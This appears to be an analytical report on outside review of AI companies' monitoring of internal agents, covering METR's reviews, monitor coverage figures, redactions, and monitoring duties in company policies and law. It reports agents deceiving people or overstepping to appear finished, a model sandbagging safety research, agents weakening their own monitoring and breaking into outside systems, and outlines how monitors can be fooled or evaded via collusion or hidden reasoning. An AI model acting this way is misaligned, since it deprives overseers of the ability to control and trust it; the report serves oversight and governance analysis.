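METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has had more access to these monitors than any other outsider. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, studied internal agents at four companies, and sent researchers into Anthropic and OpenAI to look for weaknesses in their monitoring. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it found some of the arguments for that conclusion weaker than Anthropic did.

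### METR's review of the pilot report

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its pilot sabotage report. The team also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and written and spoken answers to its questions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about scheming in its chain of thought. METR published the checklist but not the answers. To check the answers, METR arranged to interview staff who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by publication in October. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

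METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, and it accepted Anthropic's conclusion on each of the nine pathways to harm in the pilot report. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's main objection on monitoring was that this claim did not cover simple reasoning. A model may be able to recognise a test or keep quiet about a bad goal without writing anything down, and training could make either one a habit. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was. GPT-6 Astra later underperformed on safety research, often with no visible decision to do so. This fits METR's concern, although Astra is another company's model.

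Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The following year, it disclosed how much reasoning had leaked into its reward calculations. METR's questioning is probably the clearest case of an outside review improving a company's account of its own monitoring, though METR relied on Anthropic to investigate and report the answer.

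METR relied on accuracy evidence that Anthropic supplied and did not measure the monitors' accuracy itself. It considered testing the monitors on MALT, its own collection of ag 
transcripts, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers it concluded that the behaviour in MALT differed too much from what the monitors looked for. METR recommended testing the monitors on deliberately misaligned models and on incidents that people had found, and keeping better records of incidents, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be better supported. Anthropic's later tests included three models trained to sabotage and a handful of real internal transcripts.

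### The review of Opus 4.6

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time METR was "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

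METR recommended raising the coverage of Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%. This would help most with short sessions and with harm done near the end of long ones. Whenever the monitor read an action, it also read the session's earlier actions, so it had many chances to see something that an agent did early in a long session. If the sampling was random, the monitor had about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of reading an action followed by four others, but only a 10% chance of reading the last action of a session. Anthropic extended its monitoring considerably over the next six months, though in August its fuller monitor still read only a sample of the coding agents' actions.

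METR also doubted that monitoring would stop misalignment from spreading between copies of Claude. Anthropic had argued that Claude Code sessions could communicate only through plain text that monitors or employees would see. METR replied that a message that could turn one copy against its users might also work on the copy monitoring the messages. For important reviews, such as checking training environments for bad incentives, METR recommended using several different language models and having people verify the results. It also recommended red-teaming the Claude Code monitor. Anthropic's own collusion tests did little to reassure METR, because it expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial.

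METR's early results suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with their written reasoning turned off. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 but expected that it could do the same. Anthropic's case relied partly on limits on what its model could do without visible reasoning. METR wanted the company to measure those limits directly, using training to bring out the model's full ability.

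METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during an evaluation in January and Anthropic did not find the record until August.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the first, because it covers the original report. Publishing only the second would have made Anthropic's argument before METR's feedback look stronger than it was.

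### Agents at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May. It made its own assessment because a review of a company's report starts from the arguments that the company chose to make. METR asked, in effect, whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including how they used the models in-house.

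To judge whether the agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. For example, they could rebuild a complex program in another programming language without its source code. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to keep a rogue deployment hidden.

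To assess motive, METR gave more weight to incidents from system cards, private reports from the companies and cases of cheating in its own tests than to staged demonstrations and benchmarks of a model's inclinations. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This matches what OpenAI and Google DeepMind said about their own agents, though the findings are not wholly independent because some of METR's cases came from the companies.

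As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. From all this, it concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

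The reassuring half of that conclusion depends on the company investigating. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the evaluation itself, but the episode shows why this condition matters. OpenAI largely stopped the agents within days of making a serious effort to do so, but they had already done their damage.

METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. It appears not to have published a second four-company assessment by early November 2026. METR's 5 November report covers only the speed of Anthropic's research and development, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In that report, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast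 since October 2025 as before. At that pace, agents may soon be able to do things they could not do in March.

### Testing the monitors from inside

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic as part of a four-company assessment and disabled or fooled the company's monitors. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

METR and Redwood Research tried a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions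 from the monitor. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Both tests were about what an agent could do in principle, so they are not evidence that any agent had used these weaknesses. They do suggest that reviewers should expect to find flaws, because one or two outsiders at each company found new ones in about three weeks.

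A company could learn more from such a test by counting how many of the outsiders' findings it already knew about. If it knew about eight of ten, it might estimate that it knew about 80% of all the flaws, though this would probably be too high because flaws that are easy for outsiders to find are usually easy for staff too. If it had known about only two of ten, it would have a good reason to keep looking. METR's researcher at Anthropic found no flaw as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, which is also mildly reassuring.

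### Coverage, predictable gaps and chosen evidence

Outside reviewers have objected to the monitoring coverage at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR wanted Anthropic to read far more than 10% of its coding agents' actions. CNA reported an estimate that up to a quarter of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from the stronger models was not eligible for monitoring. Neither company seems to have defended the lower coverage as sufficient. Both expanded their monitoring, and OpenAI said its expansion was already under way during the review.

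Gaps in what the monitors look for are harder to fix. Anthropic tuned the later stages of its monitoring to its list of pathways to catastrophe. thezvi argues that listing eight dangers and explaining how the company has dealt with each provides little evidence about dangers not on the list. The explanation would be stronger evidence if the company had not designed its defences with those eight in mind. He also objects that the list centres on deliberate harm, although much of the damage in OpenAI's summer incidents was incidental, including damage to its training process. Anthropic maintains in its August report that its threat modelling is sufficient.

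His objection seems right about monitoring, given the dropped alerts about Mythos Preview's accidental job deletions. The company could test for such gaps by asking an outside group to choose several kinds of misbehaviour without telling the monitor's designers, then measuring how many of the staged cases reach a person.

Reviewers also depend on evidence that the company selects. For example, readers could not tell from the published figures that Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, the set of tasks with hidden harmful goals, had methodological problems. Anthropic told METR this privately, and said the model was probably worse at concealing such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

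More access would not remove this difficulty entirely. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can currently support. She writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

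Monitoring is one of the easier areas in which to make claims that outsiders can check. For example, a company could claim that its pipeline sends at least 80% of planted exfiltration attempts to a reviewer within an hour, and an outsider with access to the pipeline could test this. "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague to test. It is much harder to make a testable claim about whether models will attempt exfiltration in the first place.

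A company may also decide which of its reports get an outside review. thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR later questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

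### Redactions

METR read the text redacted from Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and Opus 4.6 report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were justified. It found those in the pilot report small and justified on balance. It thought that disclosing the five in the Opus 4.6 report would generally have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk, though it believed the company could safely have published part of one passage.

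The redactions to METR's own November report on Anthropic's research speed were more damaging. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

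Anthropic conceded part of this criticism. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That defence is reasonable for research methods, and a similar one applies to a monitor's exact weaknesses, since publishing them could teach future models how to evade the monitor. It is much less convincing for coverage, recall or the number of cases that reach a person. A company can publish those figures without explaining how to get past its monitors, and outsiders need them more than a description of any single flaw.

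### How far voluntary access limits independence

METR has had to negotiate its access, and the terms have varied considerably.

| Review | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Unredacted report, answers to questions, one staff interview | Anthropic checked the review for confidential material and changed nothing |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, early 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto publication; METR reworded one minor issue |
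| OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Systems roughly equivalent to those of its risk assessment teams | No veto; METR can publicly contest redactions |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because the public can't tell whether reviews have been blocked. If 20 of every 100 reviews are damning and companies quietly block half of those, the public sees 10 damning reviews out of 90, when the true proportion is nearly twice as high. Anthropic's veto over the Opus 4.6 review was less dangerous because METR was free to say throughout that it was conducting the review, and people would have noticed if nothing had appeared.

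The OpenAI terms give the public less information. OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape later work with outside evaluators.

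Anthropic's October terms are better. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and broad access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld information. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, since it had managed only one in 2025.

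METR still has no access to information about model architecture, although its confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring had rested largely on such information. If a later Claude model could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, METR might have to rely on Anthropic to disclose it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it model access and tokens, which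 it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR's record partly answers the objection about its independence. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026), and its researchers have exposed flaws in both companies' monitoring. But the objection about authority still holds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. A company that dislikes METR's findings can offer it less access next time or invite another reviewer.

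Some evaluators have commercial ties to the laboratories they assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

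Anthropic is also sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier. A favourable review from the lowest tier would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have withheld an unfavourable one.

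## Monitoring duties in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and in law

METR recommended that Anthropic read more than 10% of its coding agents' actions, but no published policy or law set a figure that Anthropic was failing to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written policies on catastrophic risk, and laws now add some duties. These policies and laws mostly require a developer to assess its risks and describe its safeguards, and let the developer decide how much monitoring is enough.

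### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, including a model's ability to act autonomously. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an outline written soon afterwards, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips). OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

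thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked having one threshold for deployment and another for further training. The second matters more for internal agents, because staff can use a model long before customers do. But both thresholds limited what a model could be capable of, and neither set a standard for reading what it did at work.

The second version, from April 2025, extended the framework to significant agents that OpenAI used only in-house, if they substantially advanced the state of the art. It kept two capability levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level needed safeguards before deployment, and those at the Critical level also needed them during development. AI self-improvement became a tracked risk with its own thresholds. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards became research categories, which OpenAI would study without setting thresholds for action. The framework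 listed oversight of a misaligned model's actions as one of several possible safeguards. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of several companies' policies.

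In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI doesn't explain which cases. It lists automated monitoring as one way to discover an incident, along with employee reports, user feedback and calls from the press, but doesn't specify what share of internal activity the monitoring must cover.

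The document also sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring the model and its reasoning can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. GPT-6 Astra's results against monitors that read only its reasoning suggest that it had part of the Tier 2 ability by September. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and sets no specific monitoring requirement for Tier 2 or Tier 3.

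OpenAI makes a general commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use, and it records its reasoning and what might make that reasoning no longer hold. Examples could include a sudden rise in the alert rate or a monitor that has stopped processing its inputs. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish these justifications, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them mentions monitoring.

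Axios reported in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The monitoring requirement OpenAI announced that month for training and evaluation runs was already more specific than anything in its May document.

### A safety case before further training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases covering alignment, containment and monitoring should precede further frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces such structured arguments to safety-critical industries, where the developer has to make the argument before anyone switches the system on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that safety cases could inform decisions about internal deployment.

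Asking for the argument before training would close a gap in launch-based rules. OpenAI's July incident involved a research model the company had never released, and training had rewarded some of the model's bad behaviors. An argument made only at launch would have come too late to address either problem.

The monitoring part of such a case would have to show which workloads the monitor reads, what share of planted attacks reaches a person, how quickly that person can stop a run, and why the agent can't tamper with any of these steps. For training runs, it would also have to show that monitoring isn't training the model to hide misbehavior.

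A good safety case that relies on alignment, containment and monitoring would have to show how far the three share a weakness. If each failed one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand. But a model that can fool an alignment test is probably better than average at fooling a monitor. If half of the alignment failures involved a model that also got past the monitor, and containment still failed one time in ten, all three would fail together once in 200.

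This was only a proposal, so it bound nobody. It also didn't specify who decides whether a case is good enough, which is the most important detail. OpenAI's separate plan for safety cases on internal workloads would be easier to verify, because a workload either has an approved case or doesn't.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the older of the two companies' frameworks, once contained something close to a monitoring duty. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed the ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter set for models with dangerous capabilities, to vary with the setting. Publicly available models had to withstand intensive red-teaming. For internal use, the policy would "instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

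That sentence has a clear trigger and covers internal use. But it belongs to a standard on people misusing a model, and it deals with whether trusted staff can have a version with fewer restrictions. A company could satisfy it by logging who asked for what, without checking whether an agent had sabotaged an experiment.

A separate part of the old policy, on misalignment, required Anthropic to develop what it called an affirmative case once a model could automate enough AI research. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, which quotes the policy, the case had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. In a May 2025 revision, Anthropic noted that the dangers at its lower research threshold mostly involve AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", so it clearly had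 internal agents in mind.

The affirmative case requirement called for an argument but set no figure for monitoring coverage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In principle, Anthropic would therefore have had to stop training or deploying a model if its affirmative case was inadequate.

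### What version 3 commits Anthropic to

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace of AI development if one developer pauses to build safeguards and others carry on.

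For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's main table recommends more for the industry than Anthropic promises to do itself. In the industry column, Anthropic calls for a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects that argument to include some combination of access restrictions, capability tests, evidence about the model's inclinations, and "monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally". In the company column, Anthropic promises to describe its monitoring practices in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry standard, but does not guarantee that it will.

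So the firm duty is to report on monitoring, and several details determine how much that is worth.

- Each Risk Report covers Anthropic's position on a date up to 30 days before publication.
- The report covers all released models. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of models in an earlier report. Any model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is included automatically.
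- Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model. The 30 days start when it reaches that judgement, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

Under another clause, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". For example, Anthropic could cut its fuller monitor's sampling of the coding agents from August's 25% to 5%, but it would have to tell the public, generally in the next report. It must also try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. The clause covers more of Anthropic's practice when the Risk Report is more detailed.

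Another of Anthropic's promises could apply to monitoring. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". OpenAI's full coverage of internal Codex use isn't yet strong evidence of better protection, because OpenAI published no detection rates and Anthropic's completion-only monitor read all the reasoning from its common agent tools. But a competitor that published a convincing recall figure could put pressure on Anthropic to act on this promise.

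thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the rewrite left "almost no meaningful commitments" about model releases, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. For releases that is mostly fair, although Anthropic does promise to delay development in a few situations, for example if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. For monitoring, the new version is in one way stricter than the old. The affirmative case would have come due only at a capability threshold, while the Risk Reports come due every few months and have already disclosed unmonitored agents, leaked reasoning and dropped alerts.

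### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with its competitors'. At least 200 employees see the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

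A Risk Report must undergo outside review only if it both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request an outside review. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. This check explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so the third party could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without assessing whether the monitor described in it works.

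The automated-research threshold therefore matters for monitoring, and Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed it. The test is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic revised the wording in July 2026 to clarify that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

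METR reviewed the first Risk Report's evidence on this threshold and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the risk, well before automating it fully. The miscount was minor, but the threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory, and a small survey is a weak basis for that decision.

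### "Eyes on everything" and other goals

Anthropic's most ambitious monitoring goal is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, described in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that accompanies the policy. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

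The target goes further than any duty in the two companies' policies because it covers people as well as agents, and development activity as well as coding sessions. It is also vague. Anthropic doesn't publicly define "critical", and records can be complete without all of them being read. The target sets no detection rate, and in its heading Anthropic commits only to moving "toward" the state it describes.

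It is also a goal, since Anthropic's policy describes Roadmap items as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them openly. The policy's main table lists "eyes on everything" under the words "We will", but according to a footnote, that column only summarises promises made elsewhere, so the Roadmap's weaker wording presumably applies.

Anthropic's monitoring in August was a long way from intensive coverage of its whole internal environment. In the Risk Report figures reproduced by rud.is, the completion-only monitor covered 5% of the reasoning in tool-using traffic outside the common agent tools. The fuller monitor covered 0.2% of other tool-using traffic and, inconsistently, about 0.02% of everything else, so a single harmful exchange in that last group had about a one in 5,000 chance of being checked. Low sampling may be reasonable where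 a model has no tools and can do little damage, and Anthropic extended its offline monitoring at the end of August.

Anthropic described the goal in the same words in May, with the same target date, and reported no separate milestone for it in its October update. The date matters because Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have achieved "most" of its goals by then, so it could miss this one and still meet that expectation.

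Anthropic's record on other Roadmap goals is mixed. It finished an automated red-teaming system almost three months early. It moved a security research deadline from May to September so staff could work on more urgent hardening, and then largely met the new date.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old targets, includes an alignment goal that was due on 1 October 2026 and that the company retired on 19 October. Anthropic had planned to audit risky internal models within a reasonable time of deploying them, though the Responsible Scaling Officer would usually allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete. It had also planned to check its training data regularly against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic had done much of the work by the time it retired the goal, but it had tested its alignment arguments with deliberately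 misaligned models less extensively than intended. It had also stopped checking the training data routinely, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

That may be a good use of staff time. It also shows that Anthropic can drop a goal less than three weeks after the deadline, with no consequence except that the change appears in a public log. The company does promise to try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

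### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most direct of these laws about internal use. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other topics, how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's phrase about "circumventing oversight mechanisms" echoes this provision.

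The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

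SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties in court of up to $1 million per violation. The law contains no coverage or detection figure. A voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company puts it in its legal framework. This gives companies a reason to word their promises cautiously, and "in some cases internally" is very cautious wording. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance in separate documents, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not automatically gain legal force.

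OpenAI's legal framework also sets a high threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Most misbehaviour that monitors have found, such as accidentally deleted jobs and false claims of finished work, falls far below that. Two OpenAI coding agents weakened their own monitoring, but even that would count as a critical incident only if they had used deception and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

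Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals exclude models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, so an unreleased model may be entirely exempt. For released models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, treats loss of control as a systemic risk. OpenAI's framework promises to update the company's report to regulators if integrating a model into its own systems materially increases the risk. None of these rules or commitments specifies what share of agent sessions a monitor must read.

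New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. OpenAI says its framework is designed to meet the Californian and European rules, but does not mention the RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315.

| Document | What triggers the duty | Internal use | Coverage or detection figure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
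| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Significant internal agents | None | OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board |
| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | A model falls under the laws | "In some cases" | None | OpenAI, and regulators where the law applies |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, or a riskier internal model | Models above a risk bar | None | Anthropic's executives; outsiders in limited cases |
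| Anthropic's Roadmap | Target date of 1 January 2027 | All "critical" development activity | Comprehensive records, no detection rate | Anthropic grades itself |
| SB 53 | Size of training run and revenue | Yes, for catastrophic risk | None | California's attorney general |
| EU rules | A model with systemic risk on the EU market | Partly | None | European Commission |

### The accord and the evaluator pledges

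On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could ask for monitoring figures, but the accord has no legal force, so a company that refused would breach it without breaking the law.

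Anthropic had already pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge. So far, contracts between each company and its evaluators have set the practical terms. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence. If a government adopted the proposal, an evaluator might gain access that the company can't withdraw, which METR lacks.

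### Was the reported monitoring required?

The dates suggest that SB 53 did not prompt this monitoring. Anthropic ran its first monitor on Claude Code in the summer of 2025, before California enacted SB 53. OpenAI's five months of results ended in March 2026, so its monitor was running by about October 2025, roughly three months before the law took effect. OpenAI may have anticipated the law, but the law would not have required it to monitor over 99.9% of its coding agents' traffic.

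Anthropic's 2024 rule on access controls and monitoring for internal use comes closest to being an exception. It applied by the summer of 2025, because Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards that May. But the rule was written to address misuse by people, so it did not require a monitor that looks for sabotage by the model, let alone one that reads every session.

OpenAI and Anthropic later widened their monitoring more in response to the summer's break-ins than to their frameworks or the law. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

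Both companies deserve credit for doing more than they had to. Either could have reduced its monitoring without breaking a rule, as long as it reported the change where its own policy required that. A company under commercial pressure would find monitoring easy to cut, because the effects might not show for months.

### For and against fixed coverage standards

A fixed standard, such as a requirement that a monitor read at least 99% of tool-using sessions each month, would be easy to check, whereas deciding if safeguards are "adequate" takes judgement. If OpenAI had been bound by such a figure, the 10% gap in its Codex monitoring would have been a breach with a specific date, and someone would have had a stronger reason to find it sooner.

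thezvi makes a broader argument for keeping to thresholds even in cases where the company thinks they shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much higher bar for changing them, particularly when a decision is pending. He also expects developers to act sensibly when a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold, so his complaint isn't that they ignore danger. It is that nobody else can rely on their judgement in advance.

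A common legal standard would also address Anthropic's point about competition. If monitoring costs money and slows research, a developer that does it alone is at a disadvantage, and a rule binding every large developer would remove most of it. In its June proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested that duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, and companies of that size can afford to read their own agents' records.

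Anthropic argues that fixed lists of controls for future models have proved "overly rigid", and the past year supports this. A rule written in early 2026 might well have required chain-of-thought monitoring, but by September Astra's chain of thought had become much less informative. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* defended disclosure rules partly because they preserve "private sector agility". That position is convenient for a developer, but rigid rules are a real problem when the best method changes every few months.

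A company could also satisfy a coverage rule with a poor monitor. If harmful sessions are spread evenly, a monitor that reads 99.9% of sessions and recognises 30% of the harmful ones it reads catches about 30% of all harmful sessions, while one that reads 85% and recognises 80% catches 68%. Only the less effective monitor would meet a 99% coverage rule. A company could also meet the target by leaving awkward workloads out of the total, as the difference between "eligible" and actual traffic at OpenAI shows.

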